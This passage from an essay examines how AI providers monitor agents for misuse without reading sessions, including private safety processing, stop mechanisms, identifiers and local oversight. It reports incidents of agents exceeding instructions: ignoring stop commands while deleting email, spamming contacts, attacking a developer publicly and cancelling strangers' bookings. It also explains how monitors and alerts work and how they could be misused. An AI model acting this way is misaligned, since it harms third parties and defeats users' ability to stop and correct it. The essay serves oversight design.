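| Eligible firm waiting for EFS | Nobody, after processing | Not applicable |
| Other firm | Anthropic or its cloud partner | At least 30 days |
| Household | Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, plus up to 30 days |

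The temporary exception shows that even Anthropic, which wrote the rule, didn't regard 30 days' retention as indispensable in every case. It had argued that it couldn't detect the most sophisticated misuse of these models without stored data, then let some firms go without storage for nearly three months. It presumably thought the risk tolerable for customers it knew. The live classifiers also stay on, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception in response to misuse. Households don't offer the same reassurance, since Anthropic knows little about them. Without stored sessions, Anthropic may also have trouble finding out whether misuse went undetected in those three months.

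### How Private Safety Processing works

Zero data retention normally limits OpenAI's checks to one interaction at a time. PSP lets OpenAI's software look across related interactions. A developer who wants both zero data retention and PSP has to provide storage and meet further technical requirements. If a start-up built Marta's agent this way, the process would run roughly as follows.

The content goes into storage that the start-up controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine it there for patterns, such as someone repeatedly probing the model's safeguards. If they find one, the start-up receives a full alert. OpenAI receives the activity's category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI's employees don't get the content even when the software flags it.

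The start-up has to investigate using the information in its own systems. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can send the relevant material with its appeal. It can also share content to help OpenAI investigate confirmed abuse. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that in August OpenAI had published little about what happens to a false alarm if the customer refuses to share anything.

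OpenAI also announced a version in which OpenAI itself stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and its staff don't have. The software must still be able to decrypt the content while it works, so keeping the content from staff depends as much on the system that controls when the software may use the keys as on who owns them.

### Private Retention and Safety Retention

OpenAI's documentation in November described two other arrangements that customers could easily confuse with the zero-retention version. Both allow OpenAI to hold content.

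| | Zero data retention with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where content lies | Storage the customer controls | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag |
| Who at OpenAI may read it | Nobody, unless the customer shares it | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Staff may review the flagged content |
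| How it comes to apply | The customer gets approval and sets up storage | OpenAI can impose it for particular models and customers, with written notice | The same, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks |

All three leave in place the exception for suspected child abuse images.

OpenAI used to call Private Retention "Eyes Off", a clearer name because the arrangement restricts who looks at the data but lets OpenAI keep it. For the Responses API, a common way for developers to send requests to its models, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. The exception "unless required by applicable law" also matters because a court can turn stored data into evidence, as the New York Times case showed, and a company can't cite its privacy design to refuse a valid order for data it can decrypt. With the zero-retention version, a litigant would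 have to seek the data from the customer instead.

None of the three covers OpenAI's agents endpoint, where OpenAI hosts the agent. The product most like a dot is therefore outside the privacy scheme, even for businesses.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's scheme is similar, but more of its details are public. The customer supplies storage from Amazon or Google and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. The stored records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic deletes its temporary copies after the transfer.

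Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

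Checks that look at single requests can miss an attack spread across several agents and sessions. In a recent example from Anthropic, an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

When the software finds a problem, it creates a "Safety Case" for the firm. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the case lists harm categories, its status and the identifying numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The firm's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which also receives an alert without the content. Help Net Security observed in September that the firm is now responsible for staffing the alert queue.

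Exame reports that the firm's own employees can't read the stored safety records directly because the records are in a protected format, but Abdullahi describes those employees reviewing flagged transcripts. The published accounts don't make clear how they do this. They may use the transcript numbers in the Safety Case to look up copies in the firm's ordinary logs. If so, a firm that kept no other logs would know which transcripts had been flagged but be unable to read them.

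EFS also doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, where Anthropic hosts the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore both started with the easier case, in which a developer sends requests and keeps the history.

### When the customer does all the monitoring

The European Commission went further with GPT@EC, a chat tool for its staff. It disabled the cloud provider's abuse monitoring and runs its own scanner instead, so the provider doesn't even get a safety signal from monitoring.

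This arrangement is sensible for an institution with its own security team, staff rules and data protection regulator, but in a household Marta would be scanning her own activity. Employees get less privacy from it than it might appear, because their employer now does the scanning, and many people would mind that more than scanning by a distant company. It also removes an outside check, since the provider would be less likely to notice anything the Commission's scanner missed.

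### How private is a signal?

The companies' promises mostly cover how content is stored and which people can see it. Software still reads the clinic's letter twice, once to do the errand and once to check for misuse. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its technology processes them. If private inference goes beyond PSP, then PSP alone doesn't provide that protection.

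The promises benefit Marta because most of the harms from stored sessions require someone to read them or a copy to exist, though software alone could still profile her. But a firm that uses EFS still holds a month of sessions in its own cloud account, where hackers or opposing lawyers could look for them. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities could access the systems.

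The detection rules are a weaker point because the provider could expand them. A provider that scans for bioweapons this year could also scan for tax evasion or copyright infringement next year, without moving any data or breaking a promise about storage. A government could demand the change, and customers could object only if they knew about it.

A narrow signal also protects content less than it seems to if the provider can freely change the rule that produces it. Suppose each scan returns only "yes" or "no". Someone who wrote a new rule for each scan could first check whether a stored four-digit PIN is below 5000, then roughly halve the remaining range each time. Fourteen scans would reveal any PIN, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) exceeds the 10,000 possibilities. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic does this, but a promise to release only a label is much stronger if outsiders can check that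 the rules are the same for everyone and rarely change.

The provider could fix this by keeping a public log of rule versions, like Apple's log of the software on its servers. It could publish the categories but keep the exact patterns secret from criminals, and an independent auditor could confirm that the patterns match the categories. The provider should also apply every rule equally to all customers, so that nobody can write one that targets a single customer such as Marta.

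Finally, the signal is also information about someone. When OpenAI gets an alert about suspicious activity at a bank with 50,000 employees, the person responsible could be any of them or an intruder, but an alert about a household account points to Marta. An alert labeled "Child abuse, high severity" could ruin her life if it leaked, even if it was false. Provider and customer should therefore treat signals as sensitive records, with short retention and a right to correct them.

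### The comparison with phone scanning

People argued about a similar arrangement after Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with a list from child-safety organisations and attach an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result. Apple could open only the vouchers for matching photos, and only after about 30 matches. An employee would check them before any report. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

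In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, which Apple published, Pinkas (2021) judged that the system solved a very hard problem, because photos that didn't match a list of known images would stay encrypted and private. The design was impressive on this narrow question. It would also have spared the San Francisco father whom Google reported, since his photos of his son were new and couldn't have matched the list.

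Supporters of scanning also make the moral argument that each time someone shares these images, it violates the children's privacy too. If messages and photos are encrypted and nobody scans them, the companies that carry them can't detect much of this abuse. Levy and Robinson, two senior British security officials, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that scanning on the device could be made safe in many situations and that society shouldn't have to choose between privacy and child protection.

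The best-known reply, *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), argued mainly that once every phone contained a scanner, governments would demand that it look for other things, and owners would be unable to inspect the list. It also predicted that some people would evade the scanner and others would plant matching images on innocent people's phones. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 and later made the critics' argument itself, warning that scanning for one type of content would make wider surveillance possible.

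In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to detect child sexual abuse material. The member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their joint position in November 2025.

The critics' worry about expanding lists applies even more to agent monitoring. Apple's system could only match pictures already on a list, whereas an agent monitor interprets open-ended text. A new instruction may be enough to widen its scope, and its errors will be more common than one in a trillion.

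Their complaint that scanning puts a spy inside a private device applies less well to an ordinary cloud agent. Without scanning, a phone owner could have kept the photos from everyone, but the agent's user has already sent the letter to a model on the provider's computers, so scanning there adds a second reader. If the model runs on Marta's phone or in a private cloud, though, a check that reports to the provider would be a new intrusion, and the objection would apply in full.

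I think a safety signal is defensible where it replaces employees reading stored sessions, because it gives users more privacy than they had before. It is much harder to defend when added to a service that was already private. A provider could accurately describe both as the same technology, even though they would have opposite effects on users.

### A version for households

PSP and EFS assume that the customer has cloud storage, encryption keys and a security team, but Marta has only a phone. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) suggests that the lack of equipment is the easier problem, since people use WhatsApp's private cloud without managing keys or storage.

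The harder problem is that a household may not share a firm's reasons to cooperate. A bank wants to catch an employee who misuses its account or a thief who stole its credentials, so the provider can leave the evidence and alerts with the bank. In a one-person household, the customer may be the suspect. If Marta were a fraudster and controlled the storage, she would delete the evidence before anyone scanned it.

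A household version would therefore need to keep the records out of both parties' hands for a short time. It might work like this:

1. The provider stores each session record in encrypted form. Marta's devices have a key, and so does a checking program in an enclave, but the provider's staff don't.
2. The checking program compares the last seven days of sessions. Marta's phone can verify which version is running and which categories it looks for.
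3. If the agent seems to have been hijacked or to have exceeded its instructions, the alert goes only to Marta, with the relevant step: "Your agent sent a test result to a new address. Did you want this?"
4. If the program finds signs of serious misuse, the provider receives a category and severity. Marta gets the same notice unless telling her would endanger someone.
5. After seven days the system destroys the checker's key to that record. Marta can keep her own copy or delete it.

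OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes parts of this that already exist, including a separate check before a dot acts and Custom Rules in which users set their preferences. Such a check could catch many mistakes without any stored history. The seven days of history are only for detecting misuse spread across sessions. Marta would no longer be able to delete a record instantly, but a curious employee, or a court that ordered the record released, would get only text that the provider couldn't decrypt.

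False alarms would be the most common problem. In the earlier example of ten million sessions, two automated checks still left about 100 false alerts beside 72 true ones. Employees could rule out the false ones by reading the sessions, but they can't do that when the content is kept from them. The provider could instead require repeated alerts before doing anything drastic. Suppose a million innocent people each run 200 sessions a year, and the checks wrongly flag one session in 100,000. About 2,000 people would get one false alert in a year, but only about two would get a second.

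Waiting for a second alert works only if the errors are random, and a nurse who regularly asks about overdoses may trigger the same faulty rule every week. Waiting also lets harmful users carry on. If the checks catch 72% of harmful sessions, they have only a 52% chance of catching both of a criminal's first two. A strong warning about a planned shooting couldn't wait for a second alert, but with only a label the provider would have little to tell the police. Someone planning to attack a school and someone writing thrillers about school attacks may be given the same category and severity.

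Marta's lack of bargaining power would hurt her most in an appeal. She could unlock the flagged steps for a reviewer, and a signature on the record would prove that she hadn't edited them. This is a good option if she is free to refuse. If refusing means losing an account that manages her bills, she will probably hand over whatever the provider asks for, and an employee will see her clinic letter despite the private system. The flagged steps may also contain her sister's message, which isn't only Marta's to disclose. An independent reviewer could read the material and report only "upheld" or "overturned" to the provider. Someone would have to pay for these reviews, and with thousands of appeals a year it would be tempting to automate them too.

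If a user refused to unlock any content, the provider would have to decide based on the alert's label alone. The fairest rule may be to let the provider limit risky actions, such as sending money to new recipients, after an unconfirmed alert, but not close the account. This would inconvenience some innocent users and be too lenient with some guilty ones.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on the infrastructure for these checks, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. A checker needs regular updates to catch new attacks, but daily changes would make it hard for anyone to inspect. When a checker fails, the engineers who need to find out why can't look at the content it was processing.

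An independent auditor could help with both. It would need access to the detection rules and every update to them. It could run staged sessions, some harmful and some merely odd, to test the checker without opening a real household's records. It should publish the number of alerts in each category, the share that led to a penalty and the share overturned on appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic could start collecting the same figures now from their business customers, whose security teams read the flagged transcripts and know which alerts were wrong.

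## Whether anyone can oversee an agent whose provider cannot read its sessions

Suppose Marta's agent runs on a private cloud, and her provider has built nothing like the household scheme of short-lived encrypted records and alerts. If the agent starts sending her test results to a stranger, the provider won't know. The fear that privacy leaves agents unsupervised rests on five claims:

1. Consumer agents need an overseer.
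2. Most users can't do the job.
3. Overseeing an agent requires reading its sessions.
4. Apart from the user, only the provider can read them.
5. Strong privacy stops the provider from reading them.

If all five claims are true, nobody oversees a private agent. Each is partly true, but the claims about who has to read what are the weakest. Some parts of oversight don't require the content of a session, and parties other than the provider could hold that content.

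### Whether agents need an overseer

Agents can harm people who never agreed to deal with them. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to his iMessage account in early 2026. He says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* describes an agent that publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its code. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent that found an Australian gym's website let anyone cancel other people's reservations. The agent tested this on the person at the top of a waiting list, and the cancellation went through.

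Many agents can reasonably be left unsupervised, as people's own computers are. Those computers can also send 500 messages, but the law deals with the damage afterwards, and most people accept some risk in exchange for not having a company watch what they do. An agent that only reads and summarises hardly needs an overseer, but one that can contact strangers or cancel their bookings does. Boyd had first used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest, and his account mentions no trouble until he let it write to people.

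### Whether users can do it

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company says that automated review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. These are Anthropic's own figures about programmers, published to justify interrupting users less. But independent evidence also suggests that user review is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

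Users may not notice when they stop paying attention, and if they don't, they can't decide to concentrate harder. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

However, Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Better design can also help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned interface, by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The gain is useful, but the group was small and presumably knew to look for errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests grouping an agent's actions under the user's goals instead of listing them in order, so that the user can see when the agent has strayed and change its instructions.

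Software could also check how well users oversee their agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. It also discusses "guardian agents" that alert users when their attention seems to slip. Both ideas seem better suited to offices than to households, since few people would pay for an assistant that makes deliberate mistakes.

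Users are bad at approving hundreds of steps, but they know what they asked for, so one well-timed question about an unusual message could be more useful than fifty routine prompts. The evidence therefore counts against relying on users to watch constantly, but much less against relying on them to judge a doubtful action or stop an obvious failure.

### What each part of oversight needs

Oversight consists of observing, judging, intervening and reconstructing. Judging is the strongest reason to read sessions, because it requires someone to compare what the agent did with what the user asked for.

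Observing sometimes requires much less. A counter that records none of the text could still show that an agent sent 500 messages overnight. Software that has to read the content doesn't have to store it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a filter on a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message instantly without anyone storing the conversation.

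Stopping an agent requires no content at all once someone has decided to do it. There are several ways:

- Tell the agent to stop in the chat. This works only if the model receives the instruction and follows it.
- Press a stop button in the harness. If the button cuts off the tools, the model's opinion no longer matters.
- Revoke a credential, such as the token that lets the agent into the user's mailbox. The mail service then refuses the agent's requests, wherever it is running.
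- Withdraw a model version. This stops every agent that uses it, including the ones that work.

The difference between the first two mattered for Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026 her OpenClaw agent started deleting her email even though she had told it to ask first. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox but lost her instruction in the real one. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) says this happened during compaction, when the software shortens a long history to fit the model's input. Repeated commands to stop didn't work, so Yue had to run to the Mac mini in her home that was hosting the agent and shut it down there.

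Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an order to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access and stopped acting. A company could run the same drill on a consumer agent with a fake mailbox, without exposing anyone's mail.

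Reconstruction needs a record, but the provider doesn't have to hold it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents to automatically record their activities in detail, which human agents don't do. The harness could save those records on Marta's laptop. It should save the actual tool calls as well as the model's summary. The two can differ, which is why *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends checking one against the other.

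Strong privacy prevents the staff who run Apple's Private Cloud Compute from reading sessions, but software inside a protected area can still read a session and report a label without the text, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. If a check reports to nobody, it can only block the agent's current step.

### Anonymous credentials and stopping one agent

A private cloud can make it harder to stop an agent, even though stopping one doesn't require reading its sessions. If Daniel complains about Marta's agent to an ordinary provider, the provider can find her account and suspend the agent. If her phone uses anonymous single-use credentials, the provider can't tell which requests are hers. It could withdraw the model or feature from everybody, but that might switch off a million working agents to stop one that has gone wrong. Letting the server count alerts against a long-lived credential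 would help with automatic alerts, but not with Daniel's complaint, because he doesn't know Marta's credential.

One solution is to identify the agent to the services and people it deals with. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as one chat session with Claude, especially when the system makes payments or contacts real people. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such an identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program, which makes it possible to restrict that program alone. If Marta's agent attached an identifier to its emails, her mail service could block the agent while letting her own messages through. The company running the model wouldn't need to know the identifier.

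The identifier wouldn't have to reveal Marta's name to Daniel either. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the record linking it to her and disclose that record only when necessary, as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Daniel could then have some recourse without every website learning who she is.

Identifiers create privacy risks of their own. If an agent showed the same identifier to the clinic, a shop and a dating site, the three sites could link Marta's visits. A different identifier for each site would prevent this, but would also hide that the same agent was misbehaving on all three. Providers face the same tradeoff when they compare sessions, and identifiers move it to the websites.

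*Visibility into AI Agents*, the paper by Chan and colleagues that proposed these measures, warns that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. It adds that agents could be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through a few companies, and that governments or those companies could abuse this. If websites accepted only agents from approved companies, users might have to choose a company that keeps excessive logs. Its suggested remedies include collecting less data about low-risk activities, giving business uses priority over personal ones, and starting with voluntary standards. It cites Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates, as a model for identifiers that people could add to agents they run themselves.

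Adoption has been slow, and at the end of 2025 most products in the AI Agent Index still had no stable identifier that websites could check. *AI Identity* (April 2026) found that no technical standard covered the full lifecycle of delegation to an agent, and that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Even a website that could identify an agent might therefore not know who had to pay for any damage it caused.

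Firms are in a better position. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advise them to give each agent its own identity, separate from that of the employee who launched it, with limited permissions that the firm can revoke. Households could do the same. If Marta's agent signs in with her password, she may have to change that password to lock the agent out. If the agent has its own credential, she can revoke that credential in one step and keep using her mail.

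### Who else could watch

Several parties besides the provider could take on some of the work, but each would take on some of the privacy cost too.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can stop | Privacy cost that moves to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with a local log | The whole session, if the harness saves it | The agent, and its access to her accounts | The user has to protect the log from thieves, relatives and searches |
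| Second program on the device | Data entering and leaving the agent | One step, before it happens | Another program reads everything, and its maker may receive reports |
| Device maker | Which apps run and what permissions they have | The agent's app, or its access to messages and files | The maker could learn about activity in every app |
| Websites and payment services | Actions on their own service | Those actions | They can link a person's errands if identifiers are stable |
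| Outside auditors | Code, statistics and staged sessions | Nothing directly | Small, unless they sample real sessions |
| Regulators | Whatever companies must show them | A product or model version | The state gains a route to private records |

A local log is the most complete substitute for the provider's record. Marta can use it to see the clinic letter next to the email her agent wrote after reading it. But she has to protect the log without a security team. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, that some OpenClaw users had accidentally exposed the agent's control page to the internet. Outsiders could read every credential the agent used, impersonate the owner to their contacts and insert messages into ongoing conversations. Keeping data from the provider does little for privacy if anyone on the internet can read it. A log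 should therefore be encrypted and contain no credentials, and the agent's control page should be closed to outsiders unless the owner deliberately opens it.

A second program could do some of the monitoring that users won't do. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes one, called AudAgent, that runs alongside an agent and checks what it does with personal data. Several language models first translate the agent's privacy policy into rules, and a vote among them reduces mistakes. Software on the user's device then looks for sensitive data in what the agent sends and receives, and another component compares each transfer with the rules. The user sees the transfers as they happen. In tests of agents that used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, many didn't refuse to process highly sensitive data such as US Social Security numbers through outside tools, but AudAgent could block this.

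The program checks only where data goes. It might stop Marta's test results from reaching a stranger, but it isn't built to detect that the agent has given Daniel the wrong meeting time. It is also designed for a harness that runs on the user's device, so it couldn't inspect the tools of a dot, which run on OpenAI's computers. A more general guardian agent could compare every message with Marta's instructions, but it would need a capable model of its own, and a planted email that misled the first agent's model might also mislead the guardian's.

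Device makers already decide how apps request access to contacts and messages. A phone could require the user's permission each time an agent writes to someone new, and enforce this whatever the model output. But the phone's maker may also be the agent's provider. If Google supplies both, moving oversight to the phone protects Marta only if the checks run there and send no data to Google.

Websites and payment services are well placed to prevent some harm because they process every action taken on their systems. The Australian gym only had to check that the person cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it, which required no access to anyone's agent session. Banks can also reverse many fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss extending this to other actions by agents, though they warn that easy reversals might make users and developers less careful. Reversals also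 can't undo a disclosure, such as when Daniel has read a message about Marta's diagnosis.

The same paper points out that no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs locally, and suggests that reports from people and services that deal with the agent could partly make up for this. Such reports are much more useful if they include an identifier for the agent. Without one, Daniel can report that a machine is harassing him, but an investigator may not be able to find out whose it is. Reporting systems must also deal with false complaints, which other agents could write in large numbers.

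Outside auditors could find faults that no single user would recognise. They could test whether a product's stop button works, whether its log is accurate and whether its safety checks miss staged attacks. But auditors who test a product in March can't stop Marta's agent in May, and a certificate may mean little. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that websites with privacy certificates from a company called TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

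Regulators can require companies to build and test ways to halt their AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A developer could do this without reading anyone's sessions. But halting a whole model is a disproportionate response to a fault in one household, and a developer can't halt a copy of an open model that someone has already downloaded. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today".

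Others can oversee an agent whose provider cannot read its sessions, but no single one of them can do everything a provider with access could. The user's own devices can hold the whole session, but they belong to the user, who may be the one misusing the agent. Banks and websites are independent of the user but see only the agent's dealings with them. The biggest gap is misuse spread across many accounts and services. A provider that can read sessions can sometimes detect this by comparing them, but perhaps nobody else can.

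### The four functions under four architectures

The table assumes that the products have sensible logs and stop buttons, which many do not.

| | Ordinary cloud | Cloud with hidden automated checks | Private cloud | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Provider's software and staff; the user | Provider's software; staff see only labels | Checks inside the enclave; the user's device | The user and programs on her device |
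| Judging | Provider, though it may need to ask the user | Software; the user settles doubtful cases | Software for the current request; the user | The user or a second program |
| Intervening | Provider can pause one agent, close an account or withdraw a model | The same, on the strength of a label | Software can refuse a request; the operator can withdraw a model for everyone; the user can stop her own agent | The user; websites can block actions |
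| Reconstructing | Provider's record | Stored record, if the user unlocks it before it expires | The user's log | The user's log |

Websites and payment services keep their own records under all four arrangements. From left to right in the table, the provider loses the ability to judge and reconstruct an agent's actions, while the user can keep both abilities. The provider can no longer stop one particular agent from the third column onward, where users are anonymous instead of having accounts.

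### An agent that keeps sending messages

On Wednesday evening, Marta asks her agent to make sure Daniel knows she can come to the budget meeting. He doesn't reply, so the agent writes again. At 11 p.m. she types "stop messaging Daniel" and goes to bed. The agent sends him a message every minute, and by 7:20 the next morning he has 500.

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of 12 open-source AI companions, assistants and supporting components. They found that whether a limit on an agent holds depends on whether the program enforces it or it is only written in the model's prompt. An assistant called Sentient has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another assistant, GAIA, relies on a prompt instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, so the model may repeat them if it doesn't follow the instruction. A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat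 wakes the model after a period of silence and sends whatever it writes to the user's phone, unless the model produces a specific marker for taking no action. The researchers didn't run the programs, so they can't say how often any of these designs fails.

On an ordinary cloud, the provider may still have Marta's original words, even if the harness has dropped them from the model's input. The provider's software can compare the 11:01 message with the 11:00 instruction and pause the agent after one mistake. An engineer can later read the session to learn why the instruction disappeared. None of this helps if the provider isn't checking for this kind of failure. Daniel then gets 500 messages, even though the provider could have read the session all night.

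Automated checks running privately in the cloud could stop the agent just as quickly, without an employee seeing Daniel's name. Marta is asleep and would miss an alert, so the software must be able to pause the agent until she answers. If a recent update had caused the fault, the provider would see it in statistics showing thousands of agents writing to people after being told to stop. If its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, they would need Marta or another affected user to share a session.

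This failure is hardest to handle in a private cloud. The servers keep nothing between requests, so a check inside the enclave has only the history that the harness sends with each request. If the harness has dropped "stop messaging Daniel", the agent appears to be politely following up on an unanswered email. The check might detect that this is the fortieth reminder, unless the harness has shortened that part of the history too. The operator can't find Marta's requests and pause them. Stopping the agent reliably therefore requires a stop button on her side that disconnects the mail tool and keeps it disconnected whatever the model writes next.

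Marta has the most control over the agent when everything runs on her laptop, though she also gets the least help from others. She can stop the program or disconnect the laptop, and her local log can show what went wrong. If she is away from home, she can sign in to her mail account from another device and remove the agent's access, as long as the agent has its own credential. Until she wakes up, only Daniel and the mail services can notice the problem. Daniel can block her address, and the services may limit the burst of mail as spam.

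Under all four architectures, the harness could stop an agent from sending any one person more than ten messages a day without fresh approval. Daniel would have received ten messages at most, and the harness would only have needed to count messages to each recipient. The limit has to be in code, because an instruction to the model could disappear as Marta's did. It wouldn't catch an agent that sent one unwanted message a week, but Marta or Daniel could deal with that before it became serious.

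A message limit wouldn't suit every emergency. NDTV's *I Love You* (2026) reports a claim that two OpenClaw agents each sent their sick owner more than 60 messages overnight when they got no answer, searched the laptop for an address and looked for ways to contact emergency services. The claim comes from one pseudonymous account on X. But if the owner had really collapsed, a limit of ten messages could have been harmful, so users should be able to make exceptions for people who have agreed to them.

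The case is much harder if Marta wants the messages sent and Daniel is asking her to stop. She controls the local log, stop button and guardian program, so none of them protects him. He can block one address and show the messages to the police. But if she tells the agent to open new accounts and write in different styles on several services, each service may see only a few ordinary messages. A provider that can read her sessions could see the whole plan in one of them and close her account. On a private cloud, the model might refuse to help, but the operator couldn't ban her. If she ran an open model at home, Daniel would have no operator to complain to.

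### Whether the answer should depend on the agent's powers

Letting a provider read sessions is easiest to justify when the user is the wrongdoer, the harm is serious and the victims can't see it coming. A scheme that uses an agent to defraud pensioners through dozens of new accounts meets all three conditions. Each bank sees one payment and each pensioner sees one convincing message, so the provider may be the only one who can see the whole scheme. Daniel's harassment comes close, though he knows it is happening. In such cases, the user's privacy protects her but leaves people who had no say in the matter open to harm.

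The argument for leaving an agent unmonitored is strongest when its mistakes would mainly harm its owner. An agent that searches Marta's files, summarises her letters and drafts replies for her to send is like a personal computer with better search. A mistake might waste her afternoon. If the provider monitored the agent, it would learn about her illness and read her sister's messages, while preventing very little harm to anyone else. People also write things on personal computers that would alarm a stranger, and a free society mostly leaves them alone until they act.

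The same household may want both kinds of agent, so it makes sense to base oversight on what each agent can do. *Visibility into AI Agents* similarly suggests collecting more information about riskier activities. An agent that only reads and drafts could be completely private. One that changes the user's own appointments needs a local log and a working stop button. If it can write to strangers or spend money, it should also have limits in code, its own credential and perhaps an identifier that the recipient can report. Comparing sessions across accounts could be reserved for agents with unusual reach, such as those that can open many accounts, run hundreds of copies of themselves or probe other people's computer systems.

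This is hard to apply because a browser gives an agent some of every power. An agent that can fill in a web form to book a clinic appointment can also fill one in to file a false complaint. Providers could limit measurable things, such as the number of new recipients, the amount of money and the number of agents running at once, but a patient criminal could stay below the limits. Some dangerous abilities also come from the model itself, whatever tools it has. A private agent could use a model that can manage a mailbox but can't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, though the two abilities may become difficult to separate.

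Someone determined to do harm can also download an open model and avoid providers altogether. This weakens the case for monitoring, because it may miss the most careful criminals. There is still a case for it, because many offenders are not careful, and people who want the strongest models have often had to get them from a company. A private cloud could change this by giving everyone access to a company's strongest model in sessions the company can't read. That is a reason to be more cautious about the powers of a private cloud agent than about those of a weaker model at home.

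Some people need an agent that is both private and powerful. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may want an agent to find a flat, open a bank account and write to a lawyer, and a readable record of this could put her in danger. A rule that made everyone give up privacy to get a useful agent would be hardest on people like her. Her tasks involve only a few recipients and one new account, so the agent could do them within ordinary limits without anyone reading its sessions. If she needed a more powerful agent, the product could tell her what the extra power would reveal, and to whom, before she turned it on.
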